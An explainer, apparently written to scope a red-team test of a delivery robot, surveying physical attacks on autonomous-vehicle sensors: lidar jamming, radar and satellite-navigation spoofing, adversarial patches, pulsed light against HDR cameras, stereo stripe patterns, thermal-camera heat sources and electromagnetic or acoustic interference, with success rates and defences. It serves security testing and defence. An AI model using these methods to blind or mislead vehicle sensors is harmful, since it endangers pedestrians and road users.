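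Timing randomisation does less to stop an attacker who only wants to hide something. Sato and colleagues jammed a lidar by sending pulses at a higher rate than its own, so that attack light arrived during every measurement. The attacker does not need to know when the lidar will fire. The jamming moves points to random distances, so a car appears as scattered dots. In a physical test, five real vehicles became undetectable for more than 10 seconds.

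Pulse fingerprinting was the stronger defence against removal. A lidar with this feature fires pairs of pulses with a varying gap between them and ignores echoes with the wrong gap. On the Hesai XT32, the flood of pulses affected only 113 points. Removal attacks succeeded 63% less often on average against the XT32 than against the VLP-16, while randomised timing reduced their success by 35%. In a driving simulation, a car travelling at 40 km/h hit a stationary car in all ten runs if jamming of a lidar with randomised timing began at least 17 metres away. With the XT32's level of protection, the moving car never hit the stationary one. But fingerprinting reduced the success of attacks that add false objects by only 3%, because 100 or so accepted points were often enough to create a false car.

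### An attack on fingerprinting and two new defences

Fingerprinting did less well in later tests. At a conference in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which reported removing more than 96% of the points in a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on three commercial lidars with fingerprinting. They also extended lidar attacks to vehicles moving at road speed.

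Their explanation is that some pairs of attack pulses have the right gap by chance. If the lidar accepts any gap within a tolerance τ of the correct one, and attack pulses arrive at intervals of T, the chance that some pair matches is roughly τ/T. Once T is shorter than τ, a match is certain. Faster pulses therefore defeat the check, but a laser that fires so fast overheats and loses power. The researchers avoided this by firing at the highest rate only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide.

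A manufacturer could respond with a more complicated fingerprint made of more pulses. But the total light has to stay safe for people's eyes, so N pulses can each have only 1/N of the power. According to Sato and colleagues, this reduces the lidar's range by a factor of roughly √N. Using four pulses instead of one would cut the range by about half, which most carmakers would probably not accept.

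Two defences from 2026 try to avoid that drawback. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar chip that varies the relative brightness of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. Both pulses follow the same path and lose the same fraction of their light, so the ratio of their brightness stays the same. An attacker has to match both that ratio and the gap. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements survived the attack with the defence and none did without it.

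The figure is promising, but the test was limited. The team scanned the scene twice at different brightness levels and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet run it in real time. They tested only the original jamming attack, and they acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a further defence.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the genuine echo in data that lidars normally discard. A lidar records how the light changes over its whole listening period but keeps only the strongest peak. During jamming, the real echo is usually still in the recording as a weaker peak. Modern lidars also use several receivers to listen in different directions at once. The attacker's pulses reach all the receivers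 in the same pattern, while real echoes differ because they come from different objects. The team trained a neural network to find and remove the shared pattern. On a production-ready lidar, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests.

Both defences come from researchers at Keio University in Japan who also helped to develop the attacks. That gives them unusual insight, but a red team would want to try attacks that the designers did not choose. Against false objects, the older remedy of randomising pulse timing still works reasonably well. *D-SLAMSpoof*, a March 2026 paper on using false lidar points to mislead a vehicle about its own position, calls this defence effective and says that the paper's own attack may work less well on newer lidars.

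### Radar: range from a change in frequency

Most car radars measure distance through frequency instead of timing a single pulse. The radar sends a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises at a steady rate S. An object at distance d returns the chirp after a delay of 2d/c, and by then the transmitted frequency has risen by S × 2d/c. The radar mixes the outgoing and returning signals and measures the difference, f. Rearranging gives

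d = c × f / (2 × S)

so an object twice as far away produces twice the frequency difference. The radar sends many chirps in a row, and tiny shifts from one to the next reveal how fast the object is approaching or receding.

An attacker creates a false car by sending a chirp with the same slope as the radar's own and a chosen delay. The timing must be as precise as for lidar, since an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false car by 3 metres. The attacker also has to falsify the speed. If the false car seems to approach at 10 metres per second but its distance does not shrink to match, a tracker can reject it.

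The attacker's main advantage is power. A radar's signal spreads out on its way to the object, so the amount that hits the object falls with the square of the distance. The reflection spreads out again on the way back and falls by the same factor, which means that the echo falls with the fourth power of distance. A jammer carried by the object sends its signal only one way, so that signal falls with the square:

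echo ∝ 1/R⁴, jamming ∝ 1/R², and jamming ÷ echo ∝ R²

When a car carrying a jammer moves from 50 metres to 100 metres away from a radar, its echo drops to one-sixteenth of its strength and the jamming to one-quarter, so the jamming becomes four times stronger relative to the echo. As the car comes closer, this advantage shrinks, and at some distance the echo becomes stronger than the jamming, which military engineers call burn-through. If the jammer instead sits at the roadside and hides another object, the jamming strength depends on the jammer's own distance from the radar, while the echo still weakens sixteenfold each time the hidden object's distance doubles.

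A car radar filters out signals that do not closely match its own chirp, so crude jamming wastes most of its power. An attacker who copies the chirp needs much less power.

### Adding, hiding and moving a car on radar

*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that requires no prior knowledge of the radar's settings. The attack measures a few of the radar's transmissions, estimates their slope and timing, and predicts when the next one will start. It can then add a false car, hide a real one, or do both at once to make a car seem to move.

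An attacker can hide a car from a radar by exploiting how it separates objects from background clutter. The radar sets a threshold for each point based on the strength of the surrounding signals, and reports only what rises above it. Hunt and colleagues added false clutter around a real car's echo. This raised the threshold above the echo, so the radar still received the echo but did not report the car.

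In simulations with realistic car-radar settings, attacks succeeded in more than 90% of 500 frames. In 90% of the successful frames, the false object appeared within about 1.3 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed. The removal attack had more difficulty hiding cars closer to the radar. With the attacker 75 metres from the radar, the attack signal was about as strong as the echo from a car 25 metres away, and the chance of detection dropped steeply from about that distance.

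The physical tests are weaker evidence about real cars. The researchers could not afford equipment that worked at car-radar frequencies, so they built both the attacker and the victim radar to run at a much lower frequency. The victim could separate two objects only if they were about 6 metres apart. In 100 trials, 90% of the false objects appeared within 9.7 metres of the intended distance, and an error of that size could easily put a false car in the wrong place on a road. The removal attack was more convincing. A real car drove away from the stationary radar, which lost it as soon as the attack began at 50 metres. In another test, a car carrying the attack equipment drove away from the victim's car while the radar showed it approaching.

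Other studies partly make up for the limits of the low-frequency equipment by attacking car radars. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) demonstrated false moving objects on automotive-grade radars at the frequencies they actually use. It also described using noise to remove physical objects, which casts doubt on Hunt and colleagues' claim to have been the first to do so, although their attack learns the radar's settings by itself. According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a device called mmSpoof fooled commercial car radars from more than 100 metres by altering and reflecting the radar's own signal.

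Randomising the radar's timing helps in the same limited way as it does for lidar. When Hunt and colleagues made their victim radar start each transmission at a slightly unpredictable moment, the false car no longer appeared where they wanted it. They then spread the clutter over about 1,000 metres of range, which hid the real car again. At the time, they knew of no commercial car radar that randomised its timing this way. Randomisation may also be less effective against a device like mmSpoof, which reflects the radar's own signal, so the attacker does not have to predict when it starts.

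Hunt and colleagues assumed that the attacker was in the direction where the false object should appear, whereas *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* describes a way to place false objects at chosen angles. Hunt and colleagues also attacked only the radar, so a red team should check whether another sensor covers the same area. The team should also record the positions of the attacker, the radar and the hidden object, because a success rate for hiding a car is hard to interpret without them.

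### Satellite navigation: easy to jam

A satellite-navigation receiver measures when signals arrive from at least four satellites. Each signal carries its satellite's position and the time it was sent, so the delay gives the distance to that satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix the position if the receiver had a perfect clock, but a cheap receiver doesn't, so it uses a fourth satellite to work out its clock error. Because the signal travels only one way, a nanosecond of timing error changes the measured distance by 30 cm, twice as much as for lidar, whose pulse travels out and back.

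GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground with roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts of power, which is less than the electrical noise in the receiver. The receiver can pick out a signal only because it has a copy of the code that the satellite repeats and can add up many repetitions.

Jamming is easy because the jammer can be much closer than the satellite. At 1 km, it is 20,000 times closer. Both signals travel one way and weaken with the square of distance, so if the two sent equal power towards the receiver, the jammer's would arrive 400 million times stronger. The receiver makes up some of that difference by matching the signal to the satellite's known code, but far from all of it. Buildings, hills and an antenna that faces the sky all reduce interference from a jammer on the ground.

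A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, so the machine can switch to its other sensors. A delivery robot could use wheel rotation, motion sensors and a lidar map to carry on for a while or stop safely. More expensive receivers use several antennas together to reduce their sensitivity in the direction of the jammer, which works well against one jammer but less well against many.

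### Satellite navigation: spoofing and authentication

Spoofing is harder than jamming but potentially worse, because the receiver keeps reporting a position with no indication that it is false. The civil codes are public so that anyone can build a receiver, which also lets anyone build a transmitter that imitates a satellite. The attacker has to make the receiver switch from the real signals to the false ones, preferably without a sudden jump in power, time or position that would reveal the attack.

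To shift the position that a satellite navigation receiver calculates, an attacker has to change the signals' delays relative to each other, because the receiver attributes any delay they all share to its own clock. Leading the delivery robot 10 metres off its route would require relative changes of roughly 30 nanoseconds, depending on where the satellites were in the sky. The attacker also has to know where the robot is and track it as it moves. Such an attack is feasible, since researchers have diverted a drone with false satellite signals.

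False satellite signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction, which a receiver with several antennas can detect. The satellite position can also be checked against readings from the robot's other sensors. If the satellite position drifts sideways while the wheels and lidar show the robot going straight, the software should treat the satellite position as unreliable. To avoid this check, a patient attacker would keep the drift small enough to pass as ordinary error.

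Satellites can also use cryptography to authenticate their messages. In July 2025 the European Union declared OSNMA, a free authentication service on its Galileo satellite-navigation system, operational. Each satellite uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic tag for its navigation message, then publishes the key shortly afterwards. The receiver stores the message and uses the published key to check it. A forger could not have computed the right tag before the key was published, and a digital signature proves that the keys belong to Galileo. The receiver needs to know the approximate time from another source, or an attacker could replay an old message together with its published key.

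OSNMA authenticates the orbit and clock data in a satellite's message, but the receiver also uses the signal's arrival time to calculate its position. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a short delay sends valid authentication tags with false arrival times. If the attacker rebroadcasts all the signals together from one antenna, the victim calculates the position of the antenna that recorded them. To produce a chosen position, the attacker must separate the satellites' signals and delay each one differently, which is much harder.

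Authenticating the arrival time requires a mark in the ranging code itself, the part of the signal that the receiver uses for timing. The US Air Force is testing such a scheme, Chimera, with NTS-3, an experimental satellite launched in August 2025. When Galileo's authentication service began, the civil GPS signals had no equivalent, and many existing receivers needed new software or hardware to use Galileo's tags. A red team should find out whether the receiver under test checks the tags and what it does when the check fails. If it switches to unauthenticated GPS without warning, an attacker can jam Galileo and spoof GPS.

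## Attacks on cameras with light, patterns and objects

An ordinary camera emits no signal, so an attacker has no echo to forge but can target the model that interprets the picture or the optics and processing that form it. A printed pattern attacks the model, whereas light, heat, a film on the lens or radio interference in the camera's circuits can spoil the picture before it reaches the model. Retraining may make a model ignore a pattern, but it can't restore a pedestrian who is missing from the picture.

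### Printed patterns that mislead the model

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to cause a model to make a mistake when the pattern is in view. A patch on a jacket might stop a detector from reporting the wearer, and one on a roadside board might make the detector report a car that isn't there.

To make an adversarial patch, an attacker pastes a random pattern into photographs, runs the model on them and measures its error. If the attacker has the model's weights, a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect that error. The computer makes the changes that increase the error most, then repeats the process many times.

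In stored images, the patch always appears in its exact colours, facing the camera, at a convenient size. Outdoors, it loses detail with distance. If a camera records a one-metre object as 1,000 pixels wide from a metre away, a patch half a metre wide is 50 pixels wide at 10 metres and 10 at 50 metres. From 60 degrees to one side, it appears half as wide. Glare washes out its contrast, shade changes its colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour in the digital design. The camera adds blur and compression. A car at 50 km/h travels from 50 metres away to 10 metres away in about three seconds, and the patch has to work for enough of that time to affect the car's driving.

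Attackers try to compensate by optimising over simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation. They look for the pattern p* that causes the most error on average:

p* = arg maxₚ Eₜ[ L( f( Aₜ(x, p) ), y ) ]

Here x is a photograph of a road and y is its correct interpretation. Aₜ pastes the pattern p into the photograph as it would look in a random view t, with a particular size, angle, brightness and blur. The model f interprets the result, L measures the error, and E averages the error over many views.

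The method prepares the patch only for conditions that the designer simulated, so the patch may fail in rain if the simulation left out raindrops on the lens. A good average result can also hide the fact that a patch works at 15 metres but not at 40. A pattern that has to work in many views is usually weaker in each of them than one made for that view alone, so the attacker may need a larger and more conspicuous patch.

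Success on stored images is poor evidence of success on a road. *DepthVanish*, by Xing, Cao and colleagues, found that a repeated optimised texture misled distance estimates in digital tests but performed poorly as a physical patch. According to a summary on daily.dev, some attacks on production cars fooled particular traffic-sign functions every time, but the results did not generalise.

A red team should report a patch's success at each distance and angle. If the patch fails, the team should check that the print and the simulated views were good enough before concluding that the model resisted the attack. It should also test the sensors the machine carries, because a flat patch that misleads a model estimating distance from one camera may not mislead a machine with two cameras, which can measure the distance directly.

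### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

A camera that faces headlights on a dark street can't capture both the lamps and the shadows well in one exposure. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range, or HDR. The short exposure preserves detail in the bright areas and the long one in the dark areas. The merging software is designed for lighting that stays the same across all the exposures.

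*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) broke that assumption with a pulsing light. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the software merges mismatched exposures. Depending on the camera, the final picture may come out too bright, patchy or even too dark. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens but doesn't have to touch the camera, know anything about its software or synchronise the light exactly with its exposures. The looser timing makes the attack easier to carry out than earlier laser attacks on cameras, which required constant adjustment, as *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) points out.

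The team tested seven cameras indoors, in low light, with the source 2 metres away. They also recorded with each camera under a steady light of matching brightness and under randomly timed flashes, to separate the effect of the pulses from ordinary dazzle. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker under attack than under each of those lights.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
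|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a security camera | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These figures are easy to misread because the room was already dark and both comparison lights brightened it. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under the steady light, 81.5 under random flashes and 9.0 under attack, so the attacked picture was only a little darker than the one with no added light. The camera's reaction is stronger evidence of the attack's effect, because it switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility, in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty comparison trials.

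Pulsing light can disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures of different lengths, which also complicates the explanation. On the camera without HDR, between 27% and 30% of frames lost at least half their brightness relative to the comparison lights.

Distance and ambient light severely limit the attack. On the iPhone, the change in brightness shrank by about four-fifths when the team moved the source from 2 to 8 metres away. Even dim room lighting reduced it by about nine-tenths. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day the attack never changed the brightness by more than about 8%.

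Domeke and colleagues then tried the attack outdoors on a parked car with a comma 3X, a dashboard device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They placed the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, with glare around them.

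OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under attack it showed neither. The researchers could not see the software's internal decisions, so they could not tell whether it had failed to detect the cone. They also did not test a moving car. A car with radar or lidar might still detect the obstacle, although it would need the camera for lane markings and traffic lights.

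Their proposed defence checks the exposures before merging them and discards any whose brightness doesn't match the clean or recent pattern. In 756 simulated night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the final picture's brightness fell from about 60% to 13%. But the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and an attack that affected two of them could leave the camera with little to merge. The check took about 109 milliseconds per picture in unoptimised software, but a camera recording 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each. The researchers suggested shifting the exposure times slightly at random, much as newer lidars randomise their pulses, but did not test the idea.

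### Repeating stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one hardly shifts at all:

distance = f × B / shift

where B is the gap between the lenses in metres, and f is the focal length expressed in pixels, as is the shift. To measure the shift, the software takes a small area of one picture and searches for the best match in the other.

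Stripes give the stereo software several good matches. Suppose f × B is 60 and a striped board stands 10 metres away, so the true shift is 6 pixels. If the software matches a stripe with a neighbour 2 pixels away, it will measure a shift of 4 or 8 pixels and place the board at 15 metres or 7.5 metres, which is 5 metres too far or 2.5 metres too close.

*DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that exploits false matches in stereo cameras. Two bright lights can produce similar spots in the camera's two images. The software matches the spots as if they were a single object and reports an obstacle close by.

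Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that simple repeating patterns let an attacker finely control the distance a stereo camera measures to a real obstacle, without machine learning. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration of the two pictures. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The attack also affected Intel's RealSense D435 camera, two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo with lidar.

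*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing a perception system to place part of that vehicle too close. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The research used a real vehicle at the university's controlled test site, and simulation to show that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a car travels less than 6 metres in half a second. Making an obstacle seem too far away could be worse than causing unnecessary braking, because the car might brake too late.

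The attacker doesn't need to touch the machine or access its software, but has to get a pattern onto a surface that both lenses can see. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The 20 and 12 metres are errors in the measured distance, not the attacker's distance from the machine. Railings and fences can cause the same error with no attacker present, which is why Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, also calls it a safety problem.

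This success with simple patterns seems to conflict with the poor physical results Xing and colleagues got with repeated textures. They tested optimised textures deployed as patches, then went on to optimise the intervals between the repeats, so the spacing may matter more than the texture. A red team that prints one striped board, gets no reaction and rules out the attack could easily miss the vulnerability.

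Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose comparing the similarity scores of the candidate matches. Several nearly equal high scores suggest a repeating pattern, so the software can avoid choosing a wrong distance. The team separately modified the deep-learning models to respond differently to such patterns. A tester should check what the machine does after it rejects a match, because a robot still needs the distance to the fence.

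### Heat and thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so it can pick out a pedestrian at night or in fog. Its raw readings cover a far wider range than a detection model normally accepts, and the camera compresses them into 256 levels of brightness. The simplest method, linear equalisation, makes the coldest point in view black and the hottest white:

brightness = 255 × (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

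If the readings run from 1,000 to 5,000 and a pedestrian reads 4,000, the pedestrian appears at 75% of full brightness. If a very hot object then enters the view and raises the maximum to 21,000, the pedestrian's brightness drops to 15%, not far from the background, even though the pedestrian is as warm as before.

Manufacturers try to avoid this with methods that give more of the brightness scale to common temperatures. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that one widely used method becomes linear when a scene contains many different temperatures. At one realistic setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public datasets met that condition. An attacker can then dim a pedestrian in the image by putting a heat source anywhere in the camera's view, such as at the roadside or on the vehicle ahead. The pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% with the source 2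 metres from the camera, and by 50% at 20 metres. The source cost $20 and gave off no visible light, so a supervisor watching ordinary video would probably not notice it.

In one outdoor test at night, a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 metres in front of three thermal cameras. Without a heat source, three detection models recognised the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With a heat source 5 metres away, all three models missed the pedestrian every time on two of the cameras. On the third camera, which uses its manufacturer's own equalisation method, the best model still detected the pedestrian in up to 46% of images.

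The researchers had set one of the two worst-affected cameras to behave linearly, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, so its 100% failure rate applies only to that condition. They also drove at 40 km/h towards a heat source and a pedestrian, starting 50 metres away. The models missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images from those two cameras, and in 43% to 78% from the third.

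The same team found a second weakness in calibration. Every few minutes, thermal cameras estimate the unwanted background in their readings and subtract it. If a hot object is in view around that time, the camera also subtracts some of the object. After the object has gone, a mark in its shape stays in the picture until the next calibration. A heat source shaped like a person can leave a false pedestrian in view for minutes after the attacker has left.

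On a car driving at 40 km/h, this false pedestrian fooled the models in at least 91.8%, 83.6% and 55.1% of images from the three cameras. The attacker must first get within half a metre of two of the cameras and about 3 metres of the third, for example while the car waits at a traffic light. A third weakness is in the lens, where a reflection of a hot shape can appear as a false pedestrian elsewhere in the picture. That attack required a distance of 1 to 2 metres with the team's equipment. On a vehicle moving at 2.5 km/h, it worked 24% to 76% of the time, depending on the model.

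The attacks still worked when the thermal camera was combined with an ordinary one. The researchers altered the thermal half of a recorded dataset, left the visible-light half unchanged and ran both through two fusion models. The equalisation attack lowered the pedestrian-detection score, which had been at least 0.94 out of 1, by 0.80 in one model and 0.31 in the other. The false lens reflections succeeded against both models more than 90% of the time. One of the models gives more weight to thermal data, the half under attack, on the assumption that the ordinary picture is poor in bad light.

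Two other equalisation methods also failed, and the detection models missed between 66% and 87% of pedestrians. A lens hood can reduce reflections but narrows the view. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose three changes to the camera's processing, one for each weakness. The first finds extremely hot regions and excludes them from the brightness calculation, which cut the loss in detection accuracy from 50% to 4%. The other two removed every false shape in the team's outdoor tests. A red team should also test the first fix on genuine hot objects that the vehicle needs to avoid, such as a burning car, to make sure they stay visible in the image.

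### Film over a camera or lidar

Some attackers can reach the sensor itself. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which a team from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, covers attacks on both cameras and lidars. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker places a particular kind of tape over the sensor. The attacker must touch the sensor to do this, but both types are accessible from outside, and Laskov doubts that owners check them for tape.

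The title suggests that the film changes the direction in which objects appear. If a film bent the incoming light by one degree, an object 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to one side, and an object 60 metres away would appear about a metre to one side. Errors of this size could make a parked car seem to be in the vehicle's lane, or a pedestrian in the lane seem to be on the pavement.

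Laskov gives no success rates and describes no defences. An obvious check is to compare the camera's directions with the lidar's, since sensor fusion already depends on knowing how the two line up. This would help little if the attacker covered both sensors with matching film, or if the software treated the difference as ordinary misalignment and corrected the wrong sensor. Inspecting the sensors before each journey would be simpler, though a clear film could be hard to spot. Some damage would also pass as wear, such as a small scratch on a lens cover, which can scatter a bright light into a streak across the picture.

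### What a scope limited to printed patches would miss

A test limited to printed patches shows how the model handles accurate pictures, but it excludes attacks that use pulsed light, heat or film. It could include stripes on paper, which exploit the matching process in stereo vision. However, a team that relies on optimisation would have little reason to try such a plain pattern, because the stereo attack doesn't require computing a pattern against a model.

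Such a test could also give the owner too much confidence in a particular model. In the thermal tests, the same detection model could miss every pedestrian with one camera and about half with another. A company that keeps its model but changes its camera supplier should therefore repeat the tests. It may also need the supplier's help with a fix. Domeke and colleagues had to evaluate their defence in their own software because commercial cameras do not give outsiders access to the separate exposures.

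A false thermal pedestrian can appear after the heat source has gone, so the recording should continue through at least one more calibration, and the team should note when each calibration takes place. Testers used to patches, which have no effect once out of view, may stop recording too soon. Each attack also needs a harmless comparison, such as a real fence for the stripes or a flickering LED lamp for the pulsed light. If the machine fails those too, it has a fault that will occur without an attacker.

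The delivery company's one-page scope permits light, patterns and objects, not just patches. But it keeps the thieves at least 3 metres away and forbids them to touch the robot, which rules out film and, if the robot had a thermal camera, most of the close-range heat attacks. The 3-metre minimum is hard to justify because the robot waits at kerbs among pedestrians. The company could let the team come within half a metre and briefly touch a sensor cover once, while still forbidding anyone to hold or block the robot.

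## Interference that enters through a sensor's electronics

Most of the attacks described so far reach a sensor through its intended input, such as a lens or an antenna. Energy can also enter the wires, amplifiers and tiny moving parts behind that input. An attacker using this route may not need a clear view of the lens, and a person watching the scene sees nothing unusual. But the attacker usually has to get close to the sensor and know in advance which signals that model picks up.

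### From stray energy to a measurement

A temperature sensor connected by a short wire to the circuit that reads it produces a small, slowly changing voltage. A nearby radio transmitter can induce a second voltage in the wire, which acts as an antenna. According to Xiao and colleagues, a wire picks up the most when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, so a given circuit responds strongly to some frequencies and hardly at all to others. Attackers usually find the frequencies that produce a strong response by buying the same model and testing a range of frequencies on it.

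An amplifier then enlarges both voltages. A perfect amplifier would multiply its input x by a fixed factor, and the radio oscillation would average out to zero. Real amplifiers are slightly non-linear, so the output also contains a little of the input squared:

output = a₁x + a₂x²

If the interference is an oscillation A·sin(ωt), the squared term becomes

a₂A²·sin²(ωt) = a₂A²/2 − (a₂A²/2)·cos(2ωt)

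A later filter can remove the cosine, which oscillates twice as fast as the interference. The other part, a₂A²/2, is constant and looks exactly like a change in temperature, so no later filter can remove it without removing the real reading too. An attacker can make the false temperature rise and fall by slowly varying the strength of the transmission. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace similar effects to parts inside the digitiser, including the diodes that protect its input from static electricity.

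### Aliasing, and why the filter has to come first

A digitiser measures the voltage at regular moments and ignores what happens in between. Suppose it takes 1,000 samples a second while a 10.1 kHz tone leaks into the wire. From one sample to the next, the tone completes 10.1 cycles. The ten whole cycles leave no trace, because they bring the voltage back to where it was, and the samples register only the remaining tenth of a cycle. Ten samples therefore make up one apparent cycle, and the recording contains a 100 Hz tone that was never in the wire. This is aliasing. A tone of frequency f, sampled fₛ times a second, appears at

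apparent frequency = |f − k × fₛ|

where k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ. Here that is |10,100 − 10 × 1,000| = 100 Hz. Tones at 900 Hz, 1.1 kHz and 9.9 kHz would also appear at 100 Hz, and so would a genuine 100 Hz vibration. Software that receives only the samples can't tell them apart.

Filtering therefore has to come before sampling. An analogue filter that blocks everything above 500 Hz, half the sampling rate, can remove the 10.1 kHz tone before sampling makes it look like a 100 Hz vibration. A digital filter applied after sampling could remove the tone only by removing everything at 100 Hz, including real vibrations.

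Even a filter in the right place only weakens the interference. If it reduces a 1-volt tone a hundredfold, 10 millivolts get through, which is enough to swamp a 5-millivolt signal. Interference may also enter the wiring between the filter and the digitiser, bypassing the filter.

Aliasing lets an attacker steer a false reading with small changes to the tone's frequency. In the same example, a tone at exactly 10 kHz would appear as a constant, and one at 10.001 kHz as a slow wobble of one cycle a second. The attack is also sensitive to small errors in the sensor's clock. If the clock ran 0.01% fast, the constant reading would start to wobble at about one cycle a second.

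### Sound against motion sensors

Many gyroscopes and accelerometers contain a microscopic silicon structure that moves when the device turns or speeds up. Sound at the structure's resonant frequency makes it vibrate strongly. The digitiser samples this vibration, and aliasing can make it look like slow rotation.

*Sensor Security* lists the main early demonstrations. In 2015, Son and colleagues made a drone uncontrollable by directing powerful sound at its gyroscope. Trippel and colleagues manipulated the output of accelerometers in 2017, and Tu and colleagues did the same with both gyroscopes and accelerometers in 2018. The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for such attacks was 7.7 metres, and the attacks usually used an audio amplifier that would be awkward to carry.

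A tone's effect depends heavily on its apparent frequency in the gyroscope's output. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that drone flight controllers are immune to most false oscillations above about 5 Hz. A loud tone may therefore do nothing if it appears as a 100 Hz wobble, but could make the drone rotate to correct for it if it appears as a slow turn. A red team that tries a few tones and sees no reaction has learned little about the gyroscope.

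Later researchers aimed sound at cameras. Some cameras have a stabiliser that compensates for shaking detected by a motion sensor. In 2021, Ji and colleagues used sound to make a stabiliser compensate for shaking that wasn't happening, which blurred the picture and badly degraded object detection. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues designed a printed patch that this kind of sensor attack triggers. A tester who examined such a patch without playing the sound could easily pass it as harmless.

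One defence exploits the regularity of the sound by taking samples in pairs, half a resonant cycle apart. Because sin(θ) + sin(θ + 180°) = 0, averaging each pair cancels the tone, while a real movement, which is much slower, hardly changes between the two samples. *Sensor Security* notes that this fails if the interference has already become a constant offset. A cheaper precaution is to fit a second motion sensor of a different type, since the two will usually resonate at different frequencies.

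### Coloured strips across a camera's picture

A digital camera sends its picture from the image sensor to the processor row by row, each row in its own packet. Radio interference can corrupt packets on this link, causing rows to be lost. Neighbouring rows record different colours, so after a loss the processor assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, producing strips of false colour across the picture. An anti-aliasing filter does not prevent this attack because the interference enters after the digitiser.

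In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (AAAI 2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues measured how such strips affect models that interpret traffic scenes. They simulated the strips because recording thousands of real attacks would have been slow and expensive. To check the simulation, they used 100 photographs that other researchers had re-photographed under real interference at three power levels. Twelve object detectors lost about as much accuracy on the simulated strips as on the real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that simulated and real strips are equivalent, particularly because the team had copied the number and position of the strips from the real pictures.

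They then added simulated strips to 10,000 driving images and ran three models on them. The table shows the average drop in the vehicle-detection score.

| Scene | 1–6 strips | 7–12 strips | 13–20 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 22% | 53% | 71% |
| Residential street | 12% | 38% | 61% |
| City street | 10% | 36% | 59% |

Liao and colleagues suggest that models rely on finer details in cluttered city scenes and are therefore less vulnerable to the attack. The same models' scores for marking where the car can drive fell by at most about 14%. But these scores are averages over whole images, so they can hide dangerous mistakes. In one example, a model marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the attack.

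The study doesn't cover how far away an attacker could be, and it tests each image separately, without a tracker. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a transmitter the size of a credit card, placed close to a car's camera, could produce the strips while the car was in use. An attacker's main obstacle may therefore be getting to the car unnoticed beforehand.

### Lidar timing circuits

A lidar's receiver needs a sensitive amplifier to pick up faint echoes. In *EMI-LiDAR*, Bhupathiraju, Sheldon and colleagues (2023) showed that radio interference can disturb this circuit in the VLP-16 lidar. They first placed the lidar where no laser light came back. Points still appeared when they switched on the interference, so the interference must have entered through the receiver. They then moved a small probe over a separate light detector of the kind lidars use and found the strongest effect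 beside its amplifiers.

With a real object in view, the interference moved the points nearer or farther. Some frequencies bent a flat surface into a regular wave, and others scattered its points apparently at random. Aliasing would explain this pattern. Unlike a laser attack, this one doesn't require precise aim, and the interference can pass through glass and walls.

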